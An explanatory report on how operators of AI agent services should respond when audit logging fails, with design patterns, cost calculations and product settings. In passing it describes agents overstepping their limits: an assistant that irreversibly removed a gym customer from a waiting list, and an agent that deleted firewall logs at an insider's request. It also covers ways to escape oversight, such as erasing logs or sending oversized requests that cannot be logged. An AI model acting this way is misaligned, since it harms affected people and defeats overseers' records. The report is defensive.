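Without a record, people may be unable to trace a harm or put it right. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), described an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. If nobody had recorded the removal, the gym would have seen only a shorter list, and the customer would probably never have learned why no place came up.

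Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that people can contest an agent's action only if they can reconstruct who authorised it and what information influenced it. Missing records also harm operators who have done nothing wrong. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, nobody can support a claim about an agent, including the claim that it followed the rules, without complete and obtainable records. Operators also cannot wait to see whether anything went wrong, because people may take hours or days to notice an agent's mistake (Kaffes, *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*).

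This argument is weaker where another record exists. For example, the gym's database might show who left the waiting list and when. The argument therefore supports stopping actions that could do harm and would leave no other record. Such actions are usually a small part of what a service does.

A second reason to halt is that whatever broke the log may be doing other damage. An attacker who takes over an agent has reason to erase the evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives an example without a break-in. A malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. In cases like these, investigators most need to see the actions that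 went unrecorded.

Many logging failures have ordinary causes, such as the blank configuration at Cloudflare. But in the first few minutes, an operator often cannot tell a fault from an attack. It makes sense to start with a strict response and relax it once engineers find a reassuring cause, such as a disk that filled up at its usual rate, but to keep it if somebody switched off the logging program by hand.

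Letting a service run without its log also removes much of the pressure to repair the log, since customers complain more about outages than about missing records. In a 2026 industry survey cited by Surapani and colleagues, only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible human in all their systems. Such surveys may be biased, but the figure suggests that organisations easily neglect record-keeping when nothing depends on it. An operator can keep most of the pressure without halting the service immediately by giving it a permission that expires automatically and that nobody can renew unnoticed.

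### The case for continuing

Stopping a useful service harms people immediately. Surapani and colleagues note that a control that refuses every request would score perfectly at blocking attacks but make the agent useless, and that studies almost always omit wrongful refusals. The harm from a halt depends on what people can use instead. Most of the lender's applicants can wait until tomorrow, unlike a patient with chest pain.

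Defenders of continuing can add that a missing log does not make an output worse. This is true of a single output, such as one of the lender's scores, but not always of a service over time. Srikumar argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that safety rules deal with predicted failures, while monitoring exists for the unpredicted ones. For instance, an agent might have permission for each of several lookups that together reveal more than its task requires. According to Surapani and colleagues, checks on individual requests miss this, and only a later audit can detect it. The argument for continuing is therefore good if people open the log only after a complaint, but poor if staff or automated alarms check it every day.

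A halt may also drive users to tools with no log. Surapani and colleagues observe that developers already work around approved systems that are harder to use than unapproved ones. Suppose a company's staff send 1,000 requests an hour to a logged assistant, and during a halt they take 300 of them to personal chatbots. The halt prevents 700 unrecorded requests, but the company cannot later find the other 300, which may include customer data.

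This objection is strongest for office work and long outages. Few people will switch tools over a ten-minute interruption, and a personal chatbot usually cannot pay a company's suppliers or change the company's records. The company can also make switching less tempting by keeping the harmless functions of its own assistant running.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents stop and refer the matter to a human when a situation is uncertain, and that they keep partial functionality when some functions fail. An operator can follow both recommendations if it has decided beforehand which of the agent's actions may continue without a record.

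### Five questions about each type of action

The nonprofit Partnership on AI ties the need for real-time failure detection to the stakes of an agent's actions, their reversibility and what the agent's design lets it do. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly advises organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A logging failure raises two further issues, namely what the law requires and what other evidence exists. The operator should answer these five questions for each type of action before any outage:

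1. Does a rule require a record? If a rule forbids the action without one, as UN Regulation 157 does for automated driving, the other answers don't matter. If it only requires the operator to keep records, a backup that meets its standards may be enough. Contracts and a provider's instructions count as rules here.
2. Could someone undo the action without the record? Staff can restore a supplier's old address only if they know that it changed and what it was before.
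3. Does a person review the action before it takes effect? The review counts only if the reviewer sees the details, has time to refuse and notes the decision somewhere that still works.
4. Could other data show what happened and on whose authority? A bank statement lists every payment, but not which agent requested it or who approved it.
5. What do users lose if the action stops? The answer should include what they are likely to do instead.

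Operators may be too optimistic about the fourth question. Nian and colleagues propose two measures that help. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that the record includes, and record fidelity is whether each entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action. The bank statement has excellent coverage of payments but poor fidelity.

An operator can test its backup data while the main log still works by reconstructing a day's actions from the backup and comparing the result with the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* outlines a tougher test but does not carry it out. Testers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete some fields or entries, and count how often an auditor reached the right verdict or correctly recognised that the evidence was insufficient.

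Human review is also weaker than it sounds, because users often let agents act without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, so many had probably switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. That can be good supervision, but it leaves no record of approval for the steps that nobody interrupted.

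### Matching the answers to a response

NIST's control for audit failures allows a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a degraded mode. For an AI service it helps to divide the options more finely. The table runs from the strictest response to the most lenient:

| Response | When it fits | What the agent platform would do |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | A rule forbids all the service's actions without a record, or staff suspect an attack that they cannot contain | Bring current tasks to a safe end and refuse new ones |
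| Read-only use | Nobody could later find or undo the service's changes | Look up invoices but change nothing |
| No irreversible actions | A reviewer's notes or other data would let staff find and undo the changes | Correct a supplier's address but send no payments |
| Continuation on a backup record | Other data meet any legal standard and show what happened and on whose authority | Work normally until the backup is full |
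| Continuation for a fixed time | No adequate record exists and no rule forbids the action, but stopping would do more harm than the gap | Answer general questions for 30 minutes |

If the answers support different responses, the operator should normally choose the stricter one, unless stopping would put someone in danger. The operator can also combine responses. For example, a platform might keep answering questions for half an hour after logging fails but block payments immediately.

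Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A service with the same mix could block all of these and still make more than 99% of its calls. However, nearly half of the calls in the study came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. A payments business would have a much higher share of irreversible calls. Anthropic's model Claude also classified each call separately, so the 0.8% figure does not reflect how hard it would be to undo 50 connected changes.

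Sending the irreversible actions to human reviewers would be much harder than blocking them. If 0.8% of the agent platform's 2,000 events a second needed approval, and each approval took 30 seconds, the platform would need 480 people reviewing at once. Surapani and colleagues warn that people approve mechanically when they get too many requests, and a surge of requests during an outage would probably have that effect.

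Read-only use also carries risks, because a data leak can't be undone. On Anthropic's ten-point risk scale, retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. Even a web search sends the search terms to an outside company. In read-only mode, an agent should therefore see only data that its current user is already allowed to see, and should send nothing to outside services.

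### Who may extend the time

US trucking rules specify what happens when a driver's electronic log fails. Most commercial drivers must use an electronic logging device that records their hours at the wheel. Under the rule reproduced in J. J. Keller's *ELD malfunctions and data diagnostic events*, a driver whose device malfunctions must tell the employer in writing within 24 hours, reconstruct the past seven days' records if they are not otherwise available, and keep records on paper. The employer must correct the fault within eight days of its discovery or the driver's notice, whichever comes first.

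The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) waives the extra reporting for a fault that clears itself and does not affect the record of hours (FMCSA, 2022). A company that needs more than eight days for repairs must ask an FMCSA official for an extension within five days of the driver's notice. The signed request must identify each device, give the date and place of each malfunction, describe the repair efforts and explain why the company needs more time (FMCSA, *May a motor carrier seeking to extend the period of time permitted*, 2022).

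The trucking company cannot extend its own permission, which is the most useful feature for AI operators to copy. Most AI operators have no regulator to ask, but they can give the decision to a named person outside the team that runs the service, such as a chief risk officer. An engineer on duty should be able to make the response stricter at any time but not to extend a lenient one. The agent should have no say, in line with the Australian Signals Directorate's advice that designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval.

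The *Security Autonomy Matrix* is a template for recording an organisation's decision to let an AI system act with some independence. It lists the accountable person, the harm that remains possible, the safeguard that limits it, the events that would reopen the decision and an expiry date. For a logging outage, the operator should add the time of the last record known to be safe, the actions it is allowing and the repairs it has tried. This note must be kept somewhere that does not depend on the broken log, such as in a signed email. If nobody signs an extension before the note expires, the service should automatically switch to a stricter response.

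### A cost test

Where the law leaves a choice, a simple calculation can help to settle it. Halt the action when

N × q × D > C

- N is the number of actions per hour.
- q is the chance that someone will need a particular action's record.
- D is the extra loss if that record is missing.
- C is the cost of stopping for an hour.

D covers only the harm from a bad decision that a record would have helped someone prevent or remedy. A wrongly rejected loan applicant suffers some harm even if the lender has a perfect log, and D excludes that harm.

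Suppose, using invented figures, that the lender makes 1,000 decisions an hour, someone will need the record of one decision in 500, and each needed record that is missing adds €3,000 in losses. The expected loss from continuing is 1,000 × 0.002 × €3,000 = €6,000 an hour. If applications can wait, stopping costs €4,000 an hour in delay and extra staff time, so the lender should halt. If applicants would go to a competitor instead, stopping costs €20,000 an hour, so the lender should continue.

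Halting costs the lender €4 for each applicant who waits and €20 for each who leaves, and it is cheaper than continuing as long as fewer than one in eight applicants leaves. That share will probably grow during a long outage, so continuing may become the cheaper option by the afternoon even if the lender was right to halt in the morning.

A backup can matter more than the choice between halting and continuing. If the lender can reproduce most scores from data it has kept, D might fall to €300 and the expected loss to €600 an hour. At that loss, the lender should continue even if all its applicants would wait.

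The same figures can set the length of a fixed-time permission. Each unrecorded decision has an expected loss of €6. If the lender will accept an expected loss of €3,000, it can make 500 unrecorded decisions, which takes 30 minutes. A limit on the number of decisions is safer than a limit on minutes alone, because it keeps the expected loss to €3,000 even if applications suddenly double.

The least reliable input is q. The lender can estimate it from past complaints and investigations, but these include only the harms that people noticed. With the other figures unchanged, halting is right when q is above one record in 750 if applications can wait, or above one in 150 if they are lost. Few lenders could say with confidence whether their q is above or below these thresholds.

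An attack can push q, the share of records that someone will later need, far above normal, and attacks are more common during logging failures than at other times. Suppose someone will need one record in 500 after an ordinary outage, but one in five after an attack. If 3% of logging failures are attacks, the average q is 0.03 × 0.2 + 0.97 × 0.002, or about 0.0079. The expected loss from continuing rises from €6,000 to about €23,800 an hour, so halting is the better choice even if it loses every application. An operator that estimates q from quiet periods will therefore keep running without records too often.

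The test also misleads an operator that counts only its own losses. If applicants bear €2,500 of the €3,000 and the lender bears €500, the lender calculates an expected loss of only €1,000 an hour and continues, although halting would be better overall when applications can wait. The lender may also gain from a missing record, because an applicant without evidence is less likely to win compensation. D should include losses to other people, even those who did not use the AI assistant, such as the gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list. Someone who does not profit from the service should check the estimate.

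Finally, the test does not apply where the law forbids the action without a record, so the legal question comes first in the procedure. Adding the expected fine to D does not make the action legal, even if the total is still below C.

### A triage assistant, a coding agent and a chatbot

An assistant in a hospital emergency department might ask arriving patients about their symptoms and propose how urgently each needs care. A nurse then confirms or changes the proposal. The EU AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so its logging duties will cover new systems like this, but they don't expressly require a halt when logging fails. Nobody can undo a dangerous wait, and halting the assistant could make everyone wait longer.

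In this case, the hospital should keep using the assistant and switch to a backup record. The nurse can write the symptoms, the assistant's proposal and the final decision in the patient's notes. If 60 patients arrive each hour and each entry takes a minute, writing the entries would occupy one nurse full-time, so the hospital needs to plan for the extra work.

A telephone version with no nurse needs a different response. Its advice to stay at home is effectively irreversible, because a caller who is seriously ill may not ring back in time. During a logging outage, the assistant should pass callers to a nurse instead of giving this advice. It can still tell people to call an ambulance, since an unnecessary ambulance usually does less harm than a missed heart attack.

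Developers normally keep code in a version control system, which stores each saved change and lets them restore earlier versions. A coding agent can therefore keep editing a separate copy of the code when audit logging fails, provided the changes carry the name of the person who gave it the task. But version control does not show which commands the agent ran, what data it read or what it sent elsewhere, so the operator should block outside connections and stop the agent from deleting data, changing permissions or deploying code to live systems. Even if engineers reverse a faulty deployment, they cannot always undo the damage it did to customers' data.

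If a coding agent can write directly to the audit log, the operator should stop it completely until engineers know why logging failed, because the agent may be the cause. Otherwise, the agent can usually finish what it is doing. A turn is the work an agent does between a user's message and its next stop. In Anthropic's data, the median turn took about 45 seconds, but by early 2026 the longest one in a thousand took more than 45 minutes. A ten-minute limit would let most agents finish their turn and keep the longest turns from running unrecorded for more than ten minutes.

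A general chatbot that only answers questions is the easiest of the three to leave running. In most cases no rule requires a record of each answer, and the user often has a copy of the conversation. Suppose it gives 100,000 answers an hour, someone will need the record of one in a million, and each needed record that is missing adds €3,000 in losses. The expected loss from running without records is then €300 an hour. If stopping costs five cents per answer, or €5,000 an hour, the chatbot should continue for a fixed time.

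That changes if the operator relies on the log to detect people who seek help with crimes such as fraud or hacking. Those users benefit most when nothing is recorded, so q will rise if they learn of the outage. The operator should keep the chatbot open only if a separate filter can still block such requests as they arrive. If the chatbot can send emails or make purchases, the operator should switch off those functions as soon as the log fails, even if the chatbot keeps answering questions.

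## Building the service so that unrecorded actions are rare

An operator needs its plan for a logging outage only when the service cannot write a record. Engineers can make that rare by choosing when the service writes each record, how many places can store it, and how long the service can run on local storage. Timing matters most because it determines whether an action can happen without leaving any record.

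### Logging in the background or before the action

With background logging, the service puts each record in a memory queue and carries on without waiting for it to be stored. A crash erases whatever is still in the queue. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) argues that no queue or cryptographic proof can remove this gap. If the service releases an action before storage confirms the record, a crash in between leaves an action without evidence. Record-before-act closes the gap by holding the action until storage confirms the record.

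Beshane measured the logging delay in a prototype that records whether an AI service allowed each request. When the prototype only handed each record to the operating system, the delay was about 0.14 ms and the prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second. But an operating system can keep data in memory before writing it to disk, so a power cut could destroy the record. When the prototype forced every record onto the disk before replying, the typical delay rose to 16 ms and the rate fell to about 240 requests a second. Adding workers only lengthened the delay, because the records had to enter the log one at a time.

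A wait of 16 ms would make no difference to the lender, but the platform produces 2,000 events a second, more than eight times what the prototype could store. The platform can still use record-before-act with group commit, in which many records share one forced write. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes an agent log that works this way. With 256 programs writing at once, the log accepted about 195,000 events a second, 99% of them within about 3 ms. The test used a virtual disk that may have confirmed writes before storing them, so a real disk could be slower.

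The platform's events are also much larger, averaging 50 KB against about 500 bytes in one of Arslan's test logs. If the events in the 256-program test were also about 500 bytes, the platform would need to store about as many bytes a second as Arslan's log did in that test. The platform could first save the long texts across many disks, then put only a short entry for each in the ordered log.

### An agent's tool call, step by step

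Suppose an agent on the platform is about to pay a supplier. With record-before-act, the payment runs as follows:

1. The service gives the payment a unique identifier and stores the intention, including the amount, the payee, the agent and the person who gave it the task.
2. Storage confirms the record. If no confirmation arrives within a set time, the service refuses the payment.
3. The service sends the payment to the bank, together with the identifier.
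4. The service stores the outcome, which is either the bank's reply or an error.
5. The service passes the reply to the model, which can then choose its next step.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which describes the software around a model, uses the same order. The harness logs a call with side effects before the tool starts, and logs each result before showing it to anyone. But it counts a record as written once the operating system has it, so records survive a program crash but may be lost in a power cut.

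Writing the entry first is not enough unless the service checks that the write succeeded. In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), Yu proposes reusable code that makes an audit entry before and after each agent action and on each error. The printed example sends the entry to the store but does not check whether the store accepted it. A developer who copied it unchanged could create a fail-open service that appears to record before acting.

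A crash can interrupt the payment at three points:

| When the service crashes | What the log holds | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| Before storage confirms the intention | Usually nothing | Nothing |
| After the intention is stored but before the payment goes out | An intention without an outcome | Nothing |
| After the payment goes out but before the outcome is stored | An intention without an outcome | Probably paid |

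If the log records an intention but no outcome, the bank may therefore have paid or may never have received the request. Databases have long written to a log before changing their data, and after a crash they use the log to redo or undo the change. *LogAct* (2026) explains that this does not carry over easily to agents, because an agent can take almost any action, most actions have no predefined undo, and nobody can restore the outside world from a saved copy. So the service has to ask the bank whether it paid.

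Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this by crashing an agent system that added alerts, updated tickets and changed the status of cases in a test database, which kept its own record of every change. Xu compared simple designs with a full one that stored intentions and outcomes, sent an identifier with each request, and checked the database after a crash to find out what had happened. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, each simple design made the same change more than once in 117 trials, while the full design never did.

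The identifier prevents duplicates because the database recognises a request it has already carried out, but it does not show the service what happened. When Xu switched off the step that queries the database, no change was made twice, but the outcome stayed unknown in all 100 trials where the crash came after the change but before it was recorded. An operator should find out beforehand whether each outside service accepts such identifiers and whether past requests can be looked up there. If the service supports neither, a person has to check what happened before the agent tries again.

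The full design handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the design without safeguards. It also left 75 of 100 trials unresolved when Xu made evidence writes fail, because it would not mark an action as finished without evidence. Record-before-act leaves a trace of every action that starts, but if the log fails partway through an action, the record may not show how the action ended.

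After a restart, the agent also needs to identify steps whose outcomes are uncertain. The software in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* either marks such a step "outcome unknown, check before repeating" or stops until a person resolves it. For steps whose results are in the log, *AgentRewind* (2026) returns the recorded result instead of running the tool again, so the agent can resume its task without repeating an action such as a payment.

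### Streamed answers

Chatbots usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. A service that had to store the complete answer first would leave the user looking at a blank screen, perhaps for ten seconds.

A compromise is to store the request before the model starts, then store each short piece of the answer before releasing it. With half-second pieces, a ten-second answer needs 20 writes. If each write takes 16 ms, as in Beshane's test, every piece appears 16 ms late, a delay users would not notice. If the log fails, the answer stops mid-sentence, but everything the user has seen is in the record.

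A less demanding method records only that an answer began and, later, that it ended. Kubernetes, which runs applications across many machines, does something similar for long-running requests. It can log an event after sending a response's headers and before sending the body, according to Kubernetes' *Auditing*. If an AI service did this and the log then failed, the operator would know that the user received an answer but not what it contained. That may be acceptable for a general chatbot, but the European broker in the earlier example would lack the part of the conversation that a regulator wants to see.

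### Stopping an agent partway through a task

The easiest moment to stop an agent is between two tool calls, when no action is under way. Tallam lists six ways to interrupt an agent besides allowing or refusing an action: pause the agent, refer the matter to a human, narrow the agent's powers, modify the action, defer the action until a condition is met, or roll back something already done. A pause is enough if the agent has only been reading, but not if it has booked a flight and still needs to book a hotel.

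Database engineers deal with half-finished work by building a task as a saga, a series of steps that each have a compensating action, such as cancelling a booked flight. If a later step fails, the compensating actions run in reverse order. Arslan's system requires every step that changes something to have either a compensating action or a check that the step must pass. It can also hold irreversible actions in an outbox until it has committed to the task. In one test, five loan payments went out but the notice to the customer then failed, and the system refunded all five.

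Developers can make stopping easier by having an agent do lookups first, reversible changes next, and irreversible actions last. If the agent stops early, there is then little to undo. Many of an agent's steps aren't fixed in advance, so this works best for routine tasks such as paying invoices.

A refund or cancellation also needs a record, and the agent may have to make it just after the log has failed. The platform should therefore reserve some local storage for records made while it winds down. Ten minutes of records at the normal rate would take 60 GB, so a platform with a 500 GB spool should refuse new tasks once 440 GB is full.

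In tests for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a command that an agent had started kept running after a person pressed Stop, and also after a time limit expired. The service should therefore confirm that such commands have ended before it logs the final state of the task. *L3M* (2026) uses the same procedure after a crash or a deliberate interruption to close whatever was left open. With this design, an operator also tests much of its crash recovery every time it pauses an agent.

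### SQL Server, Vault and Kubernetes make the choice explicit

Several widely used products let an administrator choose what happens when the audit log fails, without halting the whole machine:

| Product | Default | Strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| SQL Server, Microsoft's database | Once auditing is on, continue without records | Shut down the database server |
| Vault, HashiCorp's store for passwords and encryption keys | No auditing until an administrator turns it on | Once auditing is on, refuse any request that no audit device can record |
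| Kubernetes | No auditing without a policy file | Fail the request if logging fails when it arrives |

SQL Server also has a middle setting, FAIL_OPERATION, which suits AI services better than a shutdown. When the audit log fails, this setting blocks actions that would generate an audit record and lets all others continue, according to Microsoft's *CREATE SERVER AUDIT*. Administrators can limit auditing to particular tables. If the lender audited only the table that holds its credit decisions, a broken log would block new decisions, but staff could still look up opening hours or branch addresses.

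Two other settings can undermine the choice. By default, SQL Server can wait up to a second before it processes audit records, so a crash could destroy the latest ones even under a strict setting. An administrator who wants each action to wait for its record to be processed must set this delay to zero. If the administrator caps the number of audit files with MAX_FILES, audited actions fail once the cap is reached. Microsoft mentions no exception for databases set to continue, so a database that its owner believes is fail-open may stop working. The alternative setting, MAX_ROLLOVER_FILES, deletes the oldest file instead.

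Vault comes closest to a simple fail-closed rule. HashiCorp's *Audit logging* explains that Vault sends each record to every enabled audit device, which can be a file, a system log or a network connection. If no device saves the record, Vault refuses the request. A few requests are exempt, including health checks and the commands that lock and unlock Vault. HashiCorp's *Best practices for audit logging* recommends at least two devices of different types, including one that sends its records to a remote system.

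A second audit device does not help if the first one hangs. HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, an older documentation page, explains that Vault can rely on the second device if the first returns an error, but if a write to the first never finishes, Vault keeps waiting and completes no requests. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* points out that administrators cannot fix this by adding another device, because that request to Vault would be blocked too. They have to repair the device that is hanging. Engineers building an AI service can avoid this problem by setting a time limit on each write and treating a write that exceeds it as an error.

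Oversized records can also block Vault. If an entry is too large for the system log to accept, the request fails as if the device were unreachable. A very long prompt could block a fail-closed AI service in the same way. On a fail-open service, a user might avoid being recorded by making a request too long to log. Storing long texts separately and keeping the log entry short solves both problems.

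Kubernetes offers three audit logging modes. In batch mode, the default for a remote sink, it collects events in a memory buffer and drops new ones if the buffer overflows. The default buffer holds 10,000 events, which the agent platform would fill in five seconds. In blocking mode, the default for a local file, each response waits while Kubernetes processes the event. Only the third mode, blocking-strict, makes the request fail when logging fails, and only if the failure occurs as the request arrives, because Kubernetes has already done the work by the time it logs the end of a request.

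The strict mode also depends on the policy file, which lists the events to record. Strict mode relies on the event for a newly received request, but Kubernetes' own sample policy leaves that event out. An administrator who used the sample with strict mode would probably get no protection. The only reliable way to find out is to break the log in a test system and see whether requests fail.

### Observability tools keep the application running

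Developers of AI services often start with an observability tool, which records telemetry such as prompts, answers and tool calls to help them find faults. Vendors usually promise that these tools won't interrupt the application. In *Resilient observability by design* (2025), Altunyan and Padmanabhan explain that Braintrust's tool sends its logs in the background by default. If Braintrust is down, the application keeps running, and at worst some of the logged data never arrives. Developers can have the tool save failed uploads in a local folder and send them later, but they have to set this up.

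This is a sensible default for telemetry, and Braintrust is open about it. It becomes a problem when an operator uses the same data as its audit log. Altunyan and Padmanabhan suggest that developers give the tool a false address and confirm that the application still works. An operator can run the same test on its audit log, but any action that requires a record should then fail.

Some systems designed to produce evidence also fail open. NovaFabric seals records of agent runs with digital signatures, but according to its design, which Arslan quotes, capture "must never stall or fail the agent".

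### How audit logs performed in 2026 experiments

The main reason to log in the background is to avoid a delay that is small compared with the time a model takes. In Arslan's system, checking and recording a step added a median of 5.4 ms when one task ran at a time and 13.5 ms when eight ran at once. In a test with 50 loan applications, the model took a median of 1,351 ms per application and the recording system took 111 ms. The delay grew with the load, reaching about 66 ms per step with 256 tasks at once. Most of the added time was spent reading the log to decide whether a step was allowed, and adding records took much less.

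Losing records under load can be a bigger problem than recording them late. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a system that writes every decision about an agent's actions to one shared file. The log was complete when actions ran one after another, but when two programs wrote at the same time, 9.66% of the records disappeared. The loss rose to 21.93% with four programs and 31.32% with eight. At the eight-program rate, the platform would lose more than 600 events a second while every part of its logging pipeline appeared to be working.

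Jing fixed this by letting only one program write at a time and forcing each record onto the disk. Repeated tests with up to eight programs then lost no records, although each write took about 4.5 times as long. A test with a single user would never have revealed the fault, so operators should test logging at the highest load they expect and compare the number of actions with the number of records.

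A growing log can also slow down a service that checks it before acting. In Jing's system, finding a recent approval among 50,000 entries took 164 ms, because the software read the file from the beginning. Reading from the end cut this to under 1 ms. The platform writes 50,000 entries in 25 seconds, so it would have this problem almost immediately.

Operators should ask whether a quoted logging delay includes the time to force the record onto a disk. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a median of 48 microseconds per event for a log that exposes later tampering. That figure probably does not include a forced write, because Beshane's prototype needed about 4 ms to force a single record onto a disk, even with one worker.

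A second record made outside the agent also adds fairly little overhead. *Hearsay* (2026) describes a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the services it uses and keeps its own record of what passes through. The proxy added a median delay of about 1.2 ms. In runs of three coding agents, the combined log took up 2.78 times as much space as the agents' own records, mostly because it stored many near-identical copies of the same files. Without those copies, the log would have taken up 1.08 times as much.

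### How much downtime a required log adds

A service that cannot act without its log stops whenever the log fails. Suppose the service and its only log sink each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. Both work at once about 99.8% of the time (0.999 × 0.999), so the service is down for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with about 8.8 hours if it did not need the log.

A second sink removes nearly all the added downtime if either sink can accept the record. If each sink is down 0.1% of the time and they fail independently, both are down one-millionth of the time, which adds about half a minute of downtime a year.

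Real sinks are rarely independent, since they may share a network, a password or a configuration file. If 5% of sink failures hit both sinks, these shared failures take both down for 0.05 × 0.001 of a year, or about 26 minutes. Failures that overlap by chance bring the total to about 27 minutes. A third sink with the same weaknesses would not reduce the 26 minutes of shared downtime, so the operator would gain more by removing a shared cause.

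Sinks that hang can undo most of the benefit of adding a second sink. Suppose a quarter of sink failures are hangs and, as with Vault, a hang in either sink stops the service. Two sinks then add about 4.4 hours of downtime a year instead of half a minute. If all the failures were hangs, two sinks would add 17.5 hours, twice as much as one sink.

### How long a spool lasts

If a record in the spool satisfies the logging requirement, the service can keep acting while every remote sink is down. A 500 GB spool would last the platform 83 minutes at 100 MB a second, and the lender almost three years at 20 MB an hour. The lender therefore has little excuse for losing records when a remote sink fails, but the platform still needs a plan for a full spool.

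Whether 83 minutes is enough depends on the length and spacing of the outages. If the sink's 8.8 hours of downtime a year come as 18 outages of about half an hour each, the spool covers all of them, provided it can empty in between. If the downtime comes as a single outage, the platform has to stop or run without records for the last 7.4 hours.

The spool also needs time to empty, because new records keep arriving after the sink recovers. If the sink can accept 150 MB a second, only 50 MB a second is left for the backlog, and a full spool takes nearly three hours to clear. If a second outage began during that time, the spool would still be partly full. A sink that can accept only 100 MB a second would never clear the backlog.

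A spool on one machine is lost if the machine's disk fails. Copying the records to a second machine helps, but only if the service waits for the copying to finish. In one of Arslan's tests, the main log program was killed while writing, and its copy took over. One in 40 confirmed records was missing, presumably because they had not yet reached the copy. For a large payment, it is worth waiting until both machines have the record.

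### A minimum backup record

When storage runs short, the platform can make it last much longer by writing smaller records. At a minimum, each record should include the time, the action, and who or what took it and on whose behalf. It should also include a content hash, a short code computed from the full text of the request and the result, which changes if the text changes. Bindschaedler and colleagues use log entries of this kind, which take 512 bytes each. At that size, a 500 GB spool would last the platform more than five and a half days instead of 83 minutes.

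If a customer later produces the instruction it says it gave an agent, the platform can hash that copy and compare the result with the hash in its records. But nobody can recover the text from the hash, so if both sides have lost the text, the record shows only that an agent did something at a certain time. Even an extra space in the customer's copy would produce a different hash, making a genuine instruction appear false.

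The record does not prove that its contents are true. Beshane's system stores the user identity and time supplied by the calling program, without verifying either. The record also cannot show that the log is complete because, as Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge, an action can bypass the recorder.

The minimum record therefore suits actions whose details survive elsewhere, such as bank payments. It would be a poor choice for the lender, which may have to explain a rejection and has ample space for full records.

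Privacy is another reason to keep the backup small, because a spool may sit on many machines with weaker access controls than the main log. However, a hash does not always hide the original value. Someone who knows that a record contains the hash of a loan amount can hash every whole number of euros up to 100,000 in less than a second and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret key. Vault uses keyed hashes for most text by default, but it leaves numbers readable unless the client sends them as text. The operator must also preserve the key. After an administrator disables a Vault audit device, nobody can check a text against the hashes in its old entries.

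Names and times can also be personal data, so the backup needs access limits and its own deletion date. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the full texts separately from the log, so an operator can make a text unreadable by destroying its key without breaking the chain of records. Each event's key is derived from a key for the whole batch, so the operator must also destroy or replace that key. The researchers leave open whether destroying the keys would count as deletion under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, partly because the remaining details might still identify someone.

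### Limits for each client

A single client can fill even a large spool. Suppose the platform has 500 customers, and one of them sends 1,000 requests a second with 1 MB of text in each. With normal traffic, this would fill the 500 GB spool in under eight minutes. The platform should limit the amount of log data each client generates. Limiting the number of requests would help only a little, because a client could make each one larger. The average customer generates 0.2 MB a second, so a limit of 2 MB a second would leave room for busy periods. If one customer flooded the log at that limit, the spool would fill in about 82 minutes instead of 83.

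The service has to apply the limit before it accepts a request. If it accepted everything and discarded the excess records, a customer could go over the limit on purpose to make an agent act unrecorded. The service also needs to record refusals, but one count per customer per minute is enough, since a full entry for every refusal would let the customer keep flooding the log.

One short request to an agent can set off thousands of tool calls, so the platform has to count the records an agent generates as it works. If the agent reaches its customer's limit partway through a task, the service should pause it before the next tool call and use the reserved storage to finish or undo what the agent has started.

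## Detecting missing records and repairing the gap

Even a well-designed logging pipeline can lose records for months if nobody notices that they have stopped arriving. OpenAI lost part of its customers' audit logs in this way between November 2025 and February 2026.

### OpenAI's missing audit records

The loss began when engineers split one large service into several smaller ones, according to OpenAI (2026). Each service needed a particular setting to publish audit records, and the engineers set it incorrectly on one. That service kept handling requests but dropped its audit records.

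The records concerned the administration of accounts on OpenAI's API platform, which developers use to build on its models. They did not contain the models' conversations. Eighteen types of event went missing:

- API keys and service accounts: someone created, updated or deleted one (six types)
- Projects and users: someone added, updated or deleted one (six types)
- Invitations: someone sent, accepted or deleted one (three types)
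- Rate limits: someone updated or deleted one (two types)
- Organisation settings: someone updated them (one type)

An API key works like a password for a program. If an intruder had created one through the faulty service, the customer's audit log would not have shown it.

OpenAI's alerts missed the loss because a second, unrelated fault had disrupted monitoring. The company also had no alert for a fall in the number of audit records. It learned of the problem from customers and opened an incident on 19 February 2026 at 16:47 Pacific time. Engineers found messages about failed writes, traced them to the missing setting and deployed a fix at 19:04, two hours and 17 minutes later. Even if the loss began on the last day of November, it had lasted 81 days by then, so only faster detection would have shortened it much.

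Recovering the records was much harder. The next day, OpenAI asked Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, for a detailed history of database changes, but none was available. OpenAI's own copies of the changes were incomplete. On 22 February, it began restoring some of the records from the data it still had.

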